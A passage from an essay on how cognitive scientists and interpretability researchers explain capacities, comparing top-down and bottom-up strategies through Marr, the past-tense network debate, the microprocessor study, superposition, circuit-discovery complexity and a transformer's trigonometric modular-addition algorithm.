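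To specify a capacity, researchers have to describe the inputs and the behaviour, and they assume that they can do this correctly in advance. Cummins thinks everyday descriptions may be misleading, just as people wrongly expect each visible trait of an animal to correspond neatly to its genes. For example, according to Marr, one jumping spider has a retina with two diagonal strips arranged in a V, and it treats an object as a mate if it detects a red V on the object's back. Someone watching the spider might say that it recognises other spiders as potential mates, and would then be trying to explain a capacity it does not have.

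Defenders of everyday descriptions point out that people predict one another's behaviour very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Cummins answers that Ptolemy's astronomy also made successful predictions, although it was wrong. A better defence is that researchers can correct a description when they find out more, as they did with the spider. Bottom-up researchers have the same problem because, as Cummins notes, anyone who trains a network must first decide what to count as an input and as the correct response to it.

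The top-down strategy requires the researcher to be able to analyse the capacity. For example, nobody can write a program to find square roots without knowing a way to find them. The specification defines the square root of 2 as the positive number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself, but it doesn't include a method for finding this number. One method is to guess 1.5, divide 2 by the guess to get 1.333, and use the average of the two, 1.417, as the next guess. Repeating these steps gives 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Someone had to discover this method before it could be programmed. Many psychological capacities are interesting because nobody knows how people exercise them, so in Cummins's view, top-down psychologists depend on artificial intelligence to find some way of doing the task.

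A good specification can make the search for a method easier. Anyone can check a proposed square root by squaring it, and Marr and Hildreth arrived at their filter by asking what causes changes in brightness. But such reasoning is not guaranteed to produce a method. Training a network removes the need for anyone to supply one.

### Does the brain do it that way?

A successful algorithm may still be only weakly equivalent to the brain's. Zednik describes two heuristics for choosing which algorithm to test.

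Researchers use the mirroring heuristic when they assume that processes in the brain have the same mathematical structure as their description of the behaviour. Many psychologists describe perception as following Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a block looks 10 cm wide and feels 12 cm wide, and errors of touch have three times the variance of errors of sight. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate gives sight three times the weight of touch and comes to 10.5 cm. Someone who answers 10.5 cm may have a brain that represents both probability distributions and multiplies them, as the mirroring heuristic suggests, or she may have learned to give sight three times as much weight. An experimenter could distinguish the two by blurring her view on some trials, because a fixed weighting would then no longer give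 the best estimate.

Zednik warns that mirroring can also lead to impossible algorithms. Exact calculation by Bayes' rule is intractable in general, meaning it would take far too long on large problems. For example, John Anderson proposed that people sort objects into categories by working out which groupings are most probable given the objects they have seen. Ten objects can form 115,975 groupings and twenty can form about 52 trillion, so nobody could consider them all.

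The other heuristic is called tools-to-theories. Researchers who use it assume that the brain's algorithm resembles a technique that scientists already use for studying or describing the behaviour. Statisticians and computer scientists have invented many ways of approximating Bayes' rule, and Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, tried two of them on Anderson's theory alongside his own algorithm:

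- Anderson's algorithm takes the objects one at a time, puts each into the most probable category and never moves it again.
- Gibbs sampling considers all the objects together. It repeatedly takes one out and puts it back into a category chosen at random, with more probable categories more likely to be chosen.
- A particle filter takes the objects one at a time and keeps one or more running guesses, called particles, about how to sort them. It extends each guess by a random choice that favours the more probable categories.

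People often sort the same objects differently when they see them in a different order. As a simplified example, suppose a person adds an object to a category if its size is within 2 of the category's average, and otherwise starts a new category. If she sees sizes 2, 4 and 6 in that order, she puts 2 and 4 together, which makes an average of 3, and 6 gets its own category. In the reverse order, she puts 6 and 4 together and 2 gets its own.

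Gibbs sampling cannot explain such order effects, because it processes all the objects at once. Anderson's algorithm does depend on the order, but it always gives the same result for the same order. Zednik reports that the particle filter reproduced the order effects that people typically show, whereas the other two algorithms did not. Sanborn and colleagues found that a particle filter with only one particle described people's judgements well.

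Order effects are incidental to the capacity to categorise, and here they helped to choose between algorithms, much as response times did in Sternberg's memory experiment. But the result favours the particle filter only over the algorithms it was compared with. Cummins argues that experiments in general can show which of two models is better, but not how good either one is, so he recommends having many models to choose from.

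Researchers can also reject an algorithm without giving up their account of the capacity. Marr and Tomaso Poggio worked on stereo vision, in which the brain matches points in the two eyes' images to judge depth. Experiments on human vision persuaded them that people do not use their first algorithm, so they developed a second that fitted the evidence better. Marr says the computational theory stayed the same.

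Finding a plausible algorithm is often easier than finding the cells that carry it out. In one study that Zednik describes, Cao and colleagues asked why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations. They compared four random processes from fields such as physics and telephone engineering. Only one, the generalised Ehrenfest process, reproduced the pattern of times between flips. The researchers could only suggest a type of neural network that might carry out this process, and nobody knows what such networks contribute to behaviour.

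### A bag of tricks

Dennett thinks that top-down researchers are liable to consider the wrong kind of algorithm. In a passage that Edvaldsson quotes, he objects that Marr idealised the design problem by assuming that one can say what vision is for and that the brain does this job optimally. Natural selection sets no goals in advance and does not guarantee the best solution.

Dennett adds that engineers try to give each part of a machine a single function and keep the parts from interfering with one another, because unplanned interactions (side effects) usually do harm. Evolution produces vast numbers of designs without this separation. Most fail, but occasionally a useful interaction survives. Parts of the brain may therefore have several functions at once, and a researcher who looks for single-purpose parts may never think of the right design.

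In 1989 Dennett, crediting Douglas Hofstadter, had made the related point that systems designed entirely from the top down are too efficient, because every part has a job. He contrasts them with neural networks in which one hidden unit is active whenever the subject is dogs, while other units seem to respond to nothing in particular. A designer who gave every part a job would have left those other units out. But Dennett says that disabling them stops the network from working, whereas it can still recognise dogs, slightly less well, after the apparent dog unit is disabled.

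The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, whom Dennett cites as an early critic of Marr, called perception a "bag of tricks". In his view, evolution gave the visual system many shortcuts that work well enough in ordinary conditions but share no general principle. For example, people usually see a shaded disc as a bump if it is lighter at the top and as a hollow if it is lighter at the bottom, as though light always came from above.

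Marr's approach can accommodate many such tricks. Seeing the lighter-topped disc as a bump usually gives the right answer because sunlight comes from above, which is the sort of fact Marr wanted at the computational level. He also discussed an animal whose vision consists largely of tricks. The housefly controls its flight with about five separate, rigid systems. One makes the fly land whenever its view expands fast enough, which normally means that a surface is close. Another makes it chase small moving patches and is tuned to another fly a few inches away, so the fly sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Marr did not consider this optimal, but he thought that Werner Reichardt and Poggio had successfully explained it as information processing. They had worked out equations for how the fly steers.

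The psychologist Elizabeth Warrington's studies of people with brain damage influenced Marr's view of what human vision is for. Patients with damage to the left parietal lobe often could not name an object or say what it was for, but they could convey that they had perceived its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr inferred that the visual system can work out an object's shape without identifying the object. His theory made this the main purpose of vision, though he accepted that vision has others.

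Dennett's point about parts with several functions is harder to answer. A functional analysis can be correct without a separate part for each step, as with Cummins's cook. But such an analysis is harder to confirm, because a researcher cannot match each step to a group of cells that performs only that step.

### Theory before experiment

Van Rooij and Baggio argue in *Theory Before the Test* that psychologists should build theories before collecting data, even if evolution's untidy designs might seem to favor the opposite order. They think that psychologists who concentrate on discovering effects lose sight of the capacities they set out to explain. They recommend starting at Marr's computational level and following a "theoretical cycle" of specifying a capacity, checking whether the specification is plausible, and revising it if it is not. This can make a theory at least minimally plausible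 before anyone tests it experimentally.

Researchers can check whether a brain could compute the proposed function in a reasonable time. For example, a theory might say that people always find the shortest route for their errands. Fifteen errands can be done in about 1.3 trillion orders. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but every known method that guarantees the shortest route can become impractically slow as the number of errands grows. This is a reason to doubt the theory even before collecting behavioral data. Applying Bayes' rule exactly can also take too long, which is a reason to doubt that people always do it and to study approximations such as the particle filter.

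Such checks can rule out theories that could not be true of any brain, but many false theories will pass them, so experiments are still needed. The theorist may also have to change the capacity she is trying to explain. If people cannot always find the shortest route, she might propose that they find a fairly short one, and then she has to say how short. She could set the limit by measuring the routes people take, or by working out what a feasible algorithm can achieve. If she relies on the algorithm, she is no longer specifying the capacity independently of its explanation, which is the difficulty Cummins raised about chess.

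## Starting from the parts: the bottom-up strategy

A researcher who has no idea how people do something can still try to build a system that does it. In the 1980s the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a simple neural network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They chose the past tense partly because many people cited it as evidence that speakers have rules of grammar in their heads.

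### A network that learned the past tense

Children first use the past tense of only a few verbs, mostly common irregular ones, and they usually get them right ("came", "went"). As they learn more verbs, most of them regular, they also begin to say "comed" or "camed". At this stage they can form the past tense of an invented verb, such as "ricked" from "rick". Over several years, the correct irregular forms replace the errors. The usual explanation is that the child discovers a rule, applies it too widely and gradually learns the exceptions.

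Rumelhart and McClelland argued in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a system could behave as if it followed the past-tense rule without containing it. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, even though nothing in the wax represents the pattern.

Their network had 460 input units for the sound of the basic verb and 460 output units for the sound of the past tense. Every input was connected directly to every output, with no hidden layer. A set of units that are either on or off does not record the order of sounds, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping groups of three. "Came" has three groups: the start of the word, *k* and the vowel; *k*, the vowel and *m*; and the vowel, *m* and the end of the word. Each unit stood for a combination of features that many groups share, such as a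 vowel between two consonants that block the mouth. A word switched on the units that matched its groups. It also switched on many similar units, which helped the network to generalise.

All the weights started at zero. After each verb, the training procedure compared the output with the correct past tense and changed the weights only for the output units that were wrong. If a unit was off when it should have been on, its weights from all the active inputs went up by 1. If it was on when it should have been off, they went down by 1.

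Rumelhart and McClelland explained the effect of this procedure with a much smaller network, whose weights they could inspect. It had eight input units and eight output units, each numbered 1 to 8. Each input pattern activated three units, one from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8, so that 2, 5, 8 became 2, 5, 7. Of the 18 possible patterns, only 1, 4, 7 broke the rule, by staying the same.

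They first trained the small network on just those two patterns, and it learned both fairly well. When they added the other sixteen, it started to answer 1, 4, 8 to the exception, because eight of the nine patterns that contain input 7 push the network towards output 8. But only errors change the weights, so the regular patterns had little further effect once the network got nearly all of them right. The exception still produced errors, which strengthened the connections from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7 until the network got the exception right too.

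Rumelhart and McClelland trained the full network in a similar way. They began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through them ten times. Then they added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. For roughly the first twenty of these passes, forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct past tenses of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

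They also tested it on 86 verbs it had never met. It could give several answers to one verb, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and they counted any answer stronger than 0.2. The results for the 72 regular verbs were:

| Answers above 0.2 | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland emphasised that the network produced the correct form, sometimes alongside others, for 60 of the 66 verbs to which it gave any answer. It also learned some irregular patterns, since it produced "clung" as well as "clinged" for "cling". But a few of its errors were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed".

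### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), counted the same results differently, treating a verb as a failure if the network gave any wrong form or no form, which made 24 failures out of 72. Rumelhart and McClelland had excused such errors by noting that young children are not perfect either. In one experiment, children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that children grow into adults who can always produce the past tense of "soak". The network still gave no past tense for "soak" after 190 passes through its training verbs.

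They traced some of the network's failures to its lack of any way to represent "any verb". A rule that adds "-ed" to a verb applies whatever the verb sounds like. The network had only learned connections between particular features of sound, and for "jump" and "pump" these produced no answer with a strength above 0.2. It could also learn patterns found in no human language, such as adding "ik" to the front of every word that ends in a vowel, so it doesn't explain why languages lack such rules.

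Pinker and Prince also doubted that the network explained the stages children go through. Its performance on irregular verbs began to fall exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland added the 410 verbs. With a different training schedule, it could have regularised verbs first and learned the irregular forms later. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change in a child's input, but they thought it reasonable because children's vocabularies grow suddenly at some point. The explanation therefore depends on an assumption about children that cannot be tested with the network.

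Even if that assumption is right, a system with rules could go through the same stages. Pinker and Prince sketched one that collects possible rules, strengthens each rule whenever a verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. A rule's score is its strength multiplied by how well it matches the verb. In their illustration, the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, so "spoke" scores 0.75. The regular rule has a strength of 2 and a match of 0.2, so "speaked" scores only 0.4. After more regular verbs, the regular rule's strength reaches 4 and "speaked" wins with 0.8. We therefore cannot tell from the child's errors whether the child has rules or a network like Rumelhart and McClelland's.

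The dispute was about the status of the rules. Pinker and Prince accepted that a network might implement rules, in which case the rules would still describe the algorithm exactly. Rumelhart and McClelland made the stronger claim that the rule is only a description of the language. If they are right, a top-down researcher who looks for the rule in the brain won't find it.

### What the builders had to decide first

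Cummins treats the past tense as a classic case of competition between the two approaches. But connectionists also have to describe a capacity in advance when they choose a training set, and this can limit what the network learns.

Rumelhart and McClelland described verbs by their sound alone. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network would receive the same input for both, and no amount of training would enable it to reliably produce "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. A description by sound also leaves out how a verb was formed. A hockey player who hits an opponent with a raised stick has "high-sticked" him, not "high-stuck" him, because the verb comes from a noun. A top-down theorist who specified the past tense as a function from sounds to sounds would make the same mistakes.

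They also gave the network every verb already paired with its past tense, whereas a child first has to work out that "went" belongs with "go". The network modeled one part of learning the past tense, and its builders had chosen where that part began and ended.

### Where the past-tense dispute stands

Pinker and his colleagues later proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* identified three predictions of this theory: children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately. A connectionist account predicts the opposite in each case. These predictions are better tests than the percentage of correct answers because they concern how people produce the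 past tense.

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe the past tense as quasiregular, meaning that irregular forms depart from its main pattern to different degrees. "Kept" still ends in a *t* sound, like "stopped", whereas "went" shares no sounds with "go". This favours a single system that can use partial similarities, although a theory with a separate memory can also allow similar irregular verbs to support one another.

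Better networks have since weakened the complaint about poor performance. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) found that a type of network that processes sounds in order overcame many of the original model's faults. But in *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same type of network repeatedly and found that how closely its treatment of invented verbs matched people's varied from one run to the next. Even the combined results matched people's responses less closely than an older rule-based model did, so a network can learn the past tense well without learning it as people do.

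### Starting from a measured nervous system

Researchers who study a real brain can identify its parts by measurement instead of choosing them. They have sometimes hoped that single cells would be enough to explain its capacities. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the activity of individual cells could account for perception, encouraged by the discovery of cells that respond to edges, bars or, in frogs, bugs. Zednik reports that most researchers now think planning, reasoning and language depend on networks of cells.

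The worm *C. elegans* is well suited to studying a network of nerve cells because it has only about 300 of them. For their simulated worm, Izquierdo and Beer kept only the cells most likely to matter for steering towards a chemical. Some of these cells sense the chemical, some drive the muscles, and some lie between them.

In a later study with Paul Williams, they examined how information flowed through the resulting network. They proposed that some of the cells in between act as gates, which let information about the chemical reach the muscles only at certain moments. This would help a worm that swings from side to side as it moves, because it needs to turn differently depending on whether the smell gets stronger during a swing to the left or to the right. Unlike the map, this proposal explains the steering, because it describes what some of the cells contribute. Experiments are needed to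 find out whether real worms have these gates.

This is much harder to do for a human brain. Researchers who model the whole brain as a network of regions disagree on where one region ends and another begins. Some define regions by cell type, while others use the positions of the electrodes or the small blocks of tissue that a scanner records. They also count different things as connections: nerve fibres between two regions, a correlation between their activity, or a presumed influence of one on the other. Zednik observes that finding networks in the brain has become fairly easy, but knowing which of them belong in an explanation is comparatively difficult.

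Better measurements might settle some of these disagreements. Even then, a model that includes every detail of a brain may be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Its builders could run it and see it behave correctly without knowing why.

### A microprocessor as a test

When a method seems to reveal how something in a brain works, nobody can check the answer. Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied such methods to a system that engineers already understand, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early Apple and Atari machines. The simulation let them record all of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. They treated three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

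Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and about as many were necessary for all three games. Of the few hundred left, some were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but no transistor is devoted to a particular game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game may need when it starts and another may not. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were dedicated to *Donkey Kong*.

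Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to particular sights, but those transistors were only indirectly connected with brightness. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity did pick out two real features, the clock that keeps its parts in step and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these because they already knew what signals the chip used. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

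One reply is that a chip is too different from a brain for these failures to matter. A small team designed the chip, and a single broken transistor can stop it, whereas brains evolved, work with many cells in parallel, and usually survive the loss of one cell. Neuroscientists also tend to study damage to whole regions, which may have more distinct functions than single transistors. Jonas and Kording accepted that the differences are large and that generalising from processors to brains requires care.

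However, not all of the differences between chips and brains make brains easier to study. If Dennett is right that engineers separate functions more than evolution does, the chip should have been the easier case. The study shows that a method can produce clear, repeatable results about a system without explaining how it works. This does not show that the methods fail on brains, but anyone who relies on them needs a separate reason to think that they work better there.

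### Start from the problem, or let structure emerge?

Two groups of psychologists debated in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* whether research should start from the top or the bottom. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) argued for starting at the top. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) replied for the connectionists in *Letting structure emerge*.

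Griffiths and his colleagues started from the premise that many of the mind's hardest problems are problems of induction, in which the evidence fits several conclusions. For example, a child who hears "dog" a few times must work out which other animals the word covers. Griffiths and his colleagues argued that researchers should first find the ideal solution to such a problem, usually with Bayes' rule, then look for algorithms that approximate it, and only then ask how the brain carries them out. McClelland and his colleagues agreed that it can be useful to know the best solution under certain assumptions, but they denied that finding it identifies the processes that produce thought or explains how those processes develop.

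The two groups also disagreed about the knowledge people bring to these problems. Griffiths and his colleagues held that different subjects call for different forms of knowledge, such as a tree for the relations between species or a line for politicians ranked from left to right. A researcher who starts from the problem can try many such forms and see which best predicts people's guesses. Griffiths and his colleagues argued that a connectionist has less freedom, because choosing a network already limits how it can represent anything.

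McClelland and his colleagues regarded trees, rules and similar structures as approximate descriptions that are sometimes useful and often misleading. In their view, thought emerges from many simple processes, none of which contains such a structure. McClelland and Timothy Rogers had earlier trained a network on facts about living things. Like children, it learned to separate plants from animals before it separated birds from fish, although they had not given it a tree of categories. When the relations in a subject only partly fit a tree, a network can also learn the ones that don't fit.

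This repeats the past-tense dispute on a larger scale. Both sides can accept that a tree predicts many of people's guesses about animals, but they disagree about whether anything in the head corresponds to the tree. The guesses alone cannot settle that. Griffiths and his colleagues have the better argument about where to look for hypotheses, since it is easier to compare a tree with a line than to compare two sets of weights. But a hypothesis can be convenient without the brain using it, and McClelland and his colleagues were right to ask for a mechanism.

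### Working from both ends

Zednik suggests that working in both directions may be the most fruitful strategy, and notes that many researchers already do so. Top-down researchers have plenty of algorithms but often have to guess how the brain carries them out. Knowing more about the cells reduces this guesswork. Bottom-up researchers, who may not understand the models they build from their measurements, can borrow algorithms to test and mathematical methods for analysing networks. Zednik mentions methods that engineers devised for understanding deep learning networks, which might help with brains even though brains probably do not learn in the same way.

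In the microprocessor example, a researcher who knew that the games required addition could look for a group of transistors whose outputs were always the sum of their inputs. She would then be much less likely to mistake part of an adder for a *Donkey Kong* transistor. But she would still have to find the right group, and the chip might add in a way she had not considered.

Working from both ends is also more demanding, because it requires a good specification of the capacity as well as reliable measurements of the parts, and a mistake in either can spoil the explanation. It leaves less evidence for testing the explanation, too. Izquierdo and Beer chose their network's settings, such as the strengths of its connections, by how well the simulated worm steered, so its success at steering could not confirm those settings. They needed evidence they had not used to choose the settings, such as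 recordings from the cells of a real worm as it swings towards a smell.

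## Why a trained network is hard to reverse-engineer

Cummins thought that engineers who do not know how their trained network does its task are still better off than neuroscientists, because studying a network is "of course, much easier" than studying a living brain. He gave no argument for this. He is right that experiments are easier to do on a network, but an experimenter can do any experiment she likes on one and still not understand how it works.

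### What full access gives

Anyone who has a network's weights can:

- record every activation for any input;
- make exact copies, and so repeat an experiment on the same network in the same state, or undo any damage;
- set any activation or weight to any value and see how the output changes;
- save the network at every stage of training, or train it again from different random weights.

No neuroscientist can do any of this with a human brain. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, regard this as the main difference between neuroscience and interpretability research, which otherwise share goals, concepts and methods. Outsiders often have much less access to a network, because several companies that make the largest language models keep the weights secret.

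Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of their microprocessor and could disable any transistor, but they still did not find out how it carries out an instruction. Vilas and colleagues see the same problem in research on neural networks, where many studies find units whose removal spoils a behaviour but don't work out what those units do or in what order. Stopping there can mislead people who want to use the result. In one study of how a language model recalls facts, changing the parts that carried a fact was not a reliable way to edit it.

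### One part, one job

Cummins points out that the parts of a machine often have one function each because this makes faults easier to find and repair. Nobody repairs a network by replacing its units, and the loss depends only on the outputs. Training therefore does not directly favor networks in which each unit has one function.

Suppose a taxi fare is £2 a mile plus £1 for each minute of waiting. A network could have one hidden unit for the miles and another for the minutes, and add twice the first to the second. It could also have one unit for the miles plus the minutes and another for the miles minus the minutes. The fare is then one and a half times the first unit plus half the second. For 10 miles and 4 minutes, the units hold 14 and 6, and the fare is 21 + 3 = £24. This works if every trip has more miles than minutes of waiting, so that neither unit's value is negative. The two networks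 always give the same fare, so they have the same loss. A researcher who looked for a "distance unit" would find it only in the first network, because both units in the second vary with both quantities.

The rule that turns negative sums into zero acts on each unit separately, which makes some arrangements work better than others. A penalty on large weights, if training includes one, can have a similar effect. Neither guarantees an arrangement that people can easily read. Yet according to Davies and Khakzar, researchers who look for circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task) usually assume that each of the smallest pieces performs exactly one operation.

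Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared tidy and untidy networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network draws a picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. In the network that visitors had bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the network trained to draw the skull, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no particular sense.

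*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network builds related things, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, separately, and entangled because one part affects several things that ought to be independent.

The comparison covers only a few pictures and very small networks. It also favours breeding, because the trained networks had to reproduce pictures that the breeders had found without aiming at a fixed picture. It shows that two networks can draw the same picture with very different internal organisations. Kumar and his colleagues hypothesise that large language models are organised as badly as the network trained to draw the skull, but the comparison does not show this.

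### More features than units

The taxi network's untidiness is easy to undo, because half the sum of the two activations is always the distance. Recovering what a network represents is harder when it represents more things than it has units. Researchers call the things represented features, and the overlapping arrangement superposition. Here is a small example with three features and two units, which in this case can hold negative values:

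| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If we draw the three pairs of numbers as arrows from a central point, they are 120° apart. The next layer can test for a dog by multiplying the two activations by 1 and 0 and adding the results. It can test for a boat with −0.5 and 0.87, and for a tree with −0.5 and −0.87. Each test gives 1 for its own feature and −0.5 for either of the others, and the rule that turns negatives into zero removes the −0.5. Two units can therefore represent three features, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

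A picture with a dog and a boat gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87. Both tests give 0.5, so the network detects both features, but only at half strength. When all three features are present, the activations cancel to zero and the network detects nothing. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that seldom occur together, such as most subjects a text might mention. The saving also grows with the size of the layer, because a layer with hundreds of units can fit many more nearly perpendicular arrows than it has units.

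A researcher who examined unit 1 alone would find that it goes up for dogs and down for boats and trees, which doesn't correspond to anything in particular. She would have to look for directions, meaning patterns across units, without knowing in advance how many there are. According to Vilas and colleagues, some researchers had assumed that single units carry the meaningful features, but evidence for superposition led the field to look for directions instead. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool for finding them, are also networks that researchers have to train and interpret.

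### Searching for a circuit

Large networks make all of this slower, and they also contain too many combinations of units to test one by one. Suppose that ten of a layer's 512 units are enough to produce some behaviour, and we want to know which ten. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of ten, so a computer that tested a billion sets every second would need nearly 10,000 years to test them all, though a cleverer method might not have to test every set.

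Whether such methods exist is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied this theory to networks made of ordinary layers of units in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain many such layers. A central idea in the paper is the sufficient circuit, a set of units that still gives the network's output when all the other units are turned off. The table gives some of the paper's results. Each applies to a single input or, if the question needs several, to a known set of inputs.

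| What the researcher wants | Result |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | Intractable |
| A small set of units whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| A small set of units that, given their activations from one input, make the network respond to other inputs as it does to that one | Intractable |
| A small set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Intractable |
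| A sufficient circuit of any size, and one unit that it cannot lose | Tractable |
| Units that respond strongly to one group of inputs and not to another | Tractable |

The intractable questions have no fast general method unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, though no one has disproved it. This holds even if the network is shallow or we accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. Finding a small sufficient circuit is even harder if it has to work for every possible input, which may explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that works on their test inputs but fails on others. Some questions remain open, such as whether there is a fast way to find a sufficient circuit of any size with no superfluous units.

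The fifth row is easy because one can switch off units one at a time until the output first changes. The units that were on just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the last unit switched off. This takes at most 512 tests for 512 units. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time if doing so makes little difference, is well suited to finding such circuits. But these circuits may contain many units that contribute nothing, and a different order of removal may produce a different circuit. Davies and Khakzar describe the general problem, that different analyses yield different circuits for the same behaviour, as perhaps the greatest challenge in this kind of research. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that the evidence may not determine a single explanation.

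These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every network, but one might still exist for the networks engineers train, whose structure could make the search easier. Computers regularly solve large cases of other problems that are intractable in this sense, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing those techniques for some of the single-input questions. They accept that trained networks might have such structure, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which assumptions would be safe.

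Researchers can sometimes find a network's algorithm without searching through sets of units. The best example is a network that adds.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit *p*, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2 because 9 − 7 = 2. Small networks learn to do this well, and some use trigonometry to do it.

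Imagine the numbers 0 to 6 equally spaced around a circle, so that each step is a seventh of a turn. Moving five steps and then four leads to the same place as moving two. To turn this into an answer, the network gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

Here *k*, called the frequency, is a whole number from 1 to *p* − 1. It sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle here is *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p* turns. If *p* is prime, this is a whole number only when *p* divides *a* + *b* − *c*, which means that *c* is the right answer. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the scores are:

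| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38 over the runners-up. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding the scores increases the right answer's margin.

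The network never has to work out *a* + *b* as an ordinary number. It starts from the position of each input on the circle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. For *k* = 1, these are −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

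sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of the number 2. To score a candidate *c*, the network multiplies these values by the candidate's cosine and sine, respectively, and adds the products. By a third identity, the sum equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

### Taking a small transformer apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a transformer they had trained to add modulo *p* = 113. The transformer had one layer of attention (the part that combines information from different positions in the input) followed by 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

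The first clue Nanda and his colleagues found was that activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. They measured these rhythms with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. There are 56 distinct frequencies for *p* = 113, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights that turn the hidden units into scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at these frequencies. When the researchers combined the hidden activations as those weights do, the results closely approximated the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). The formula for the score, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

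A formula can fit a network's activations without describing what produces its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened:

- They found 433 hidden units that a simple formula with a single frequency described well, and replaced their activations with the formula's values. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.
- They removed each of the five frequencies in turn from the scores, and the loss rose significantly each time.
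- They removed everything except the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%.
- They removed the ten patterns of hidden activity (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the scores depend on. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

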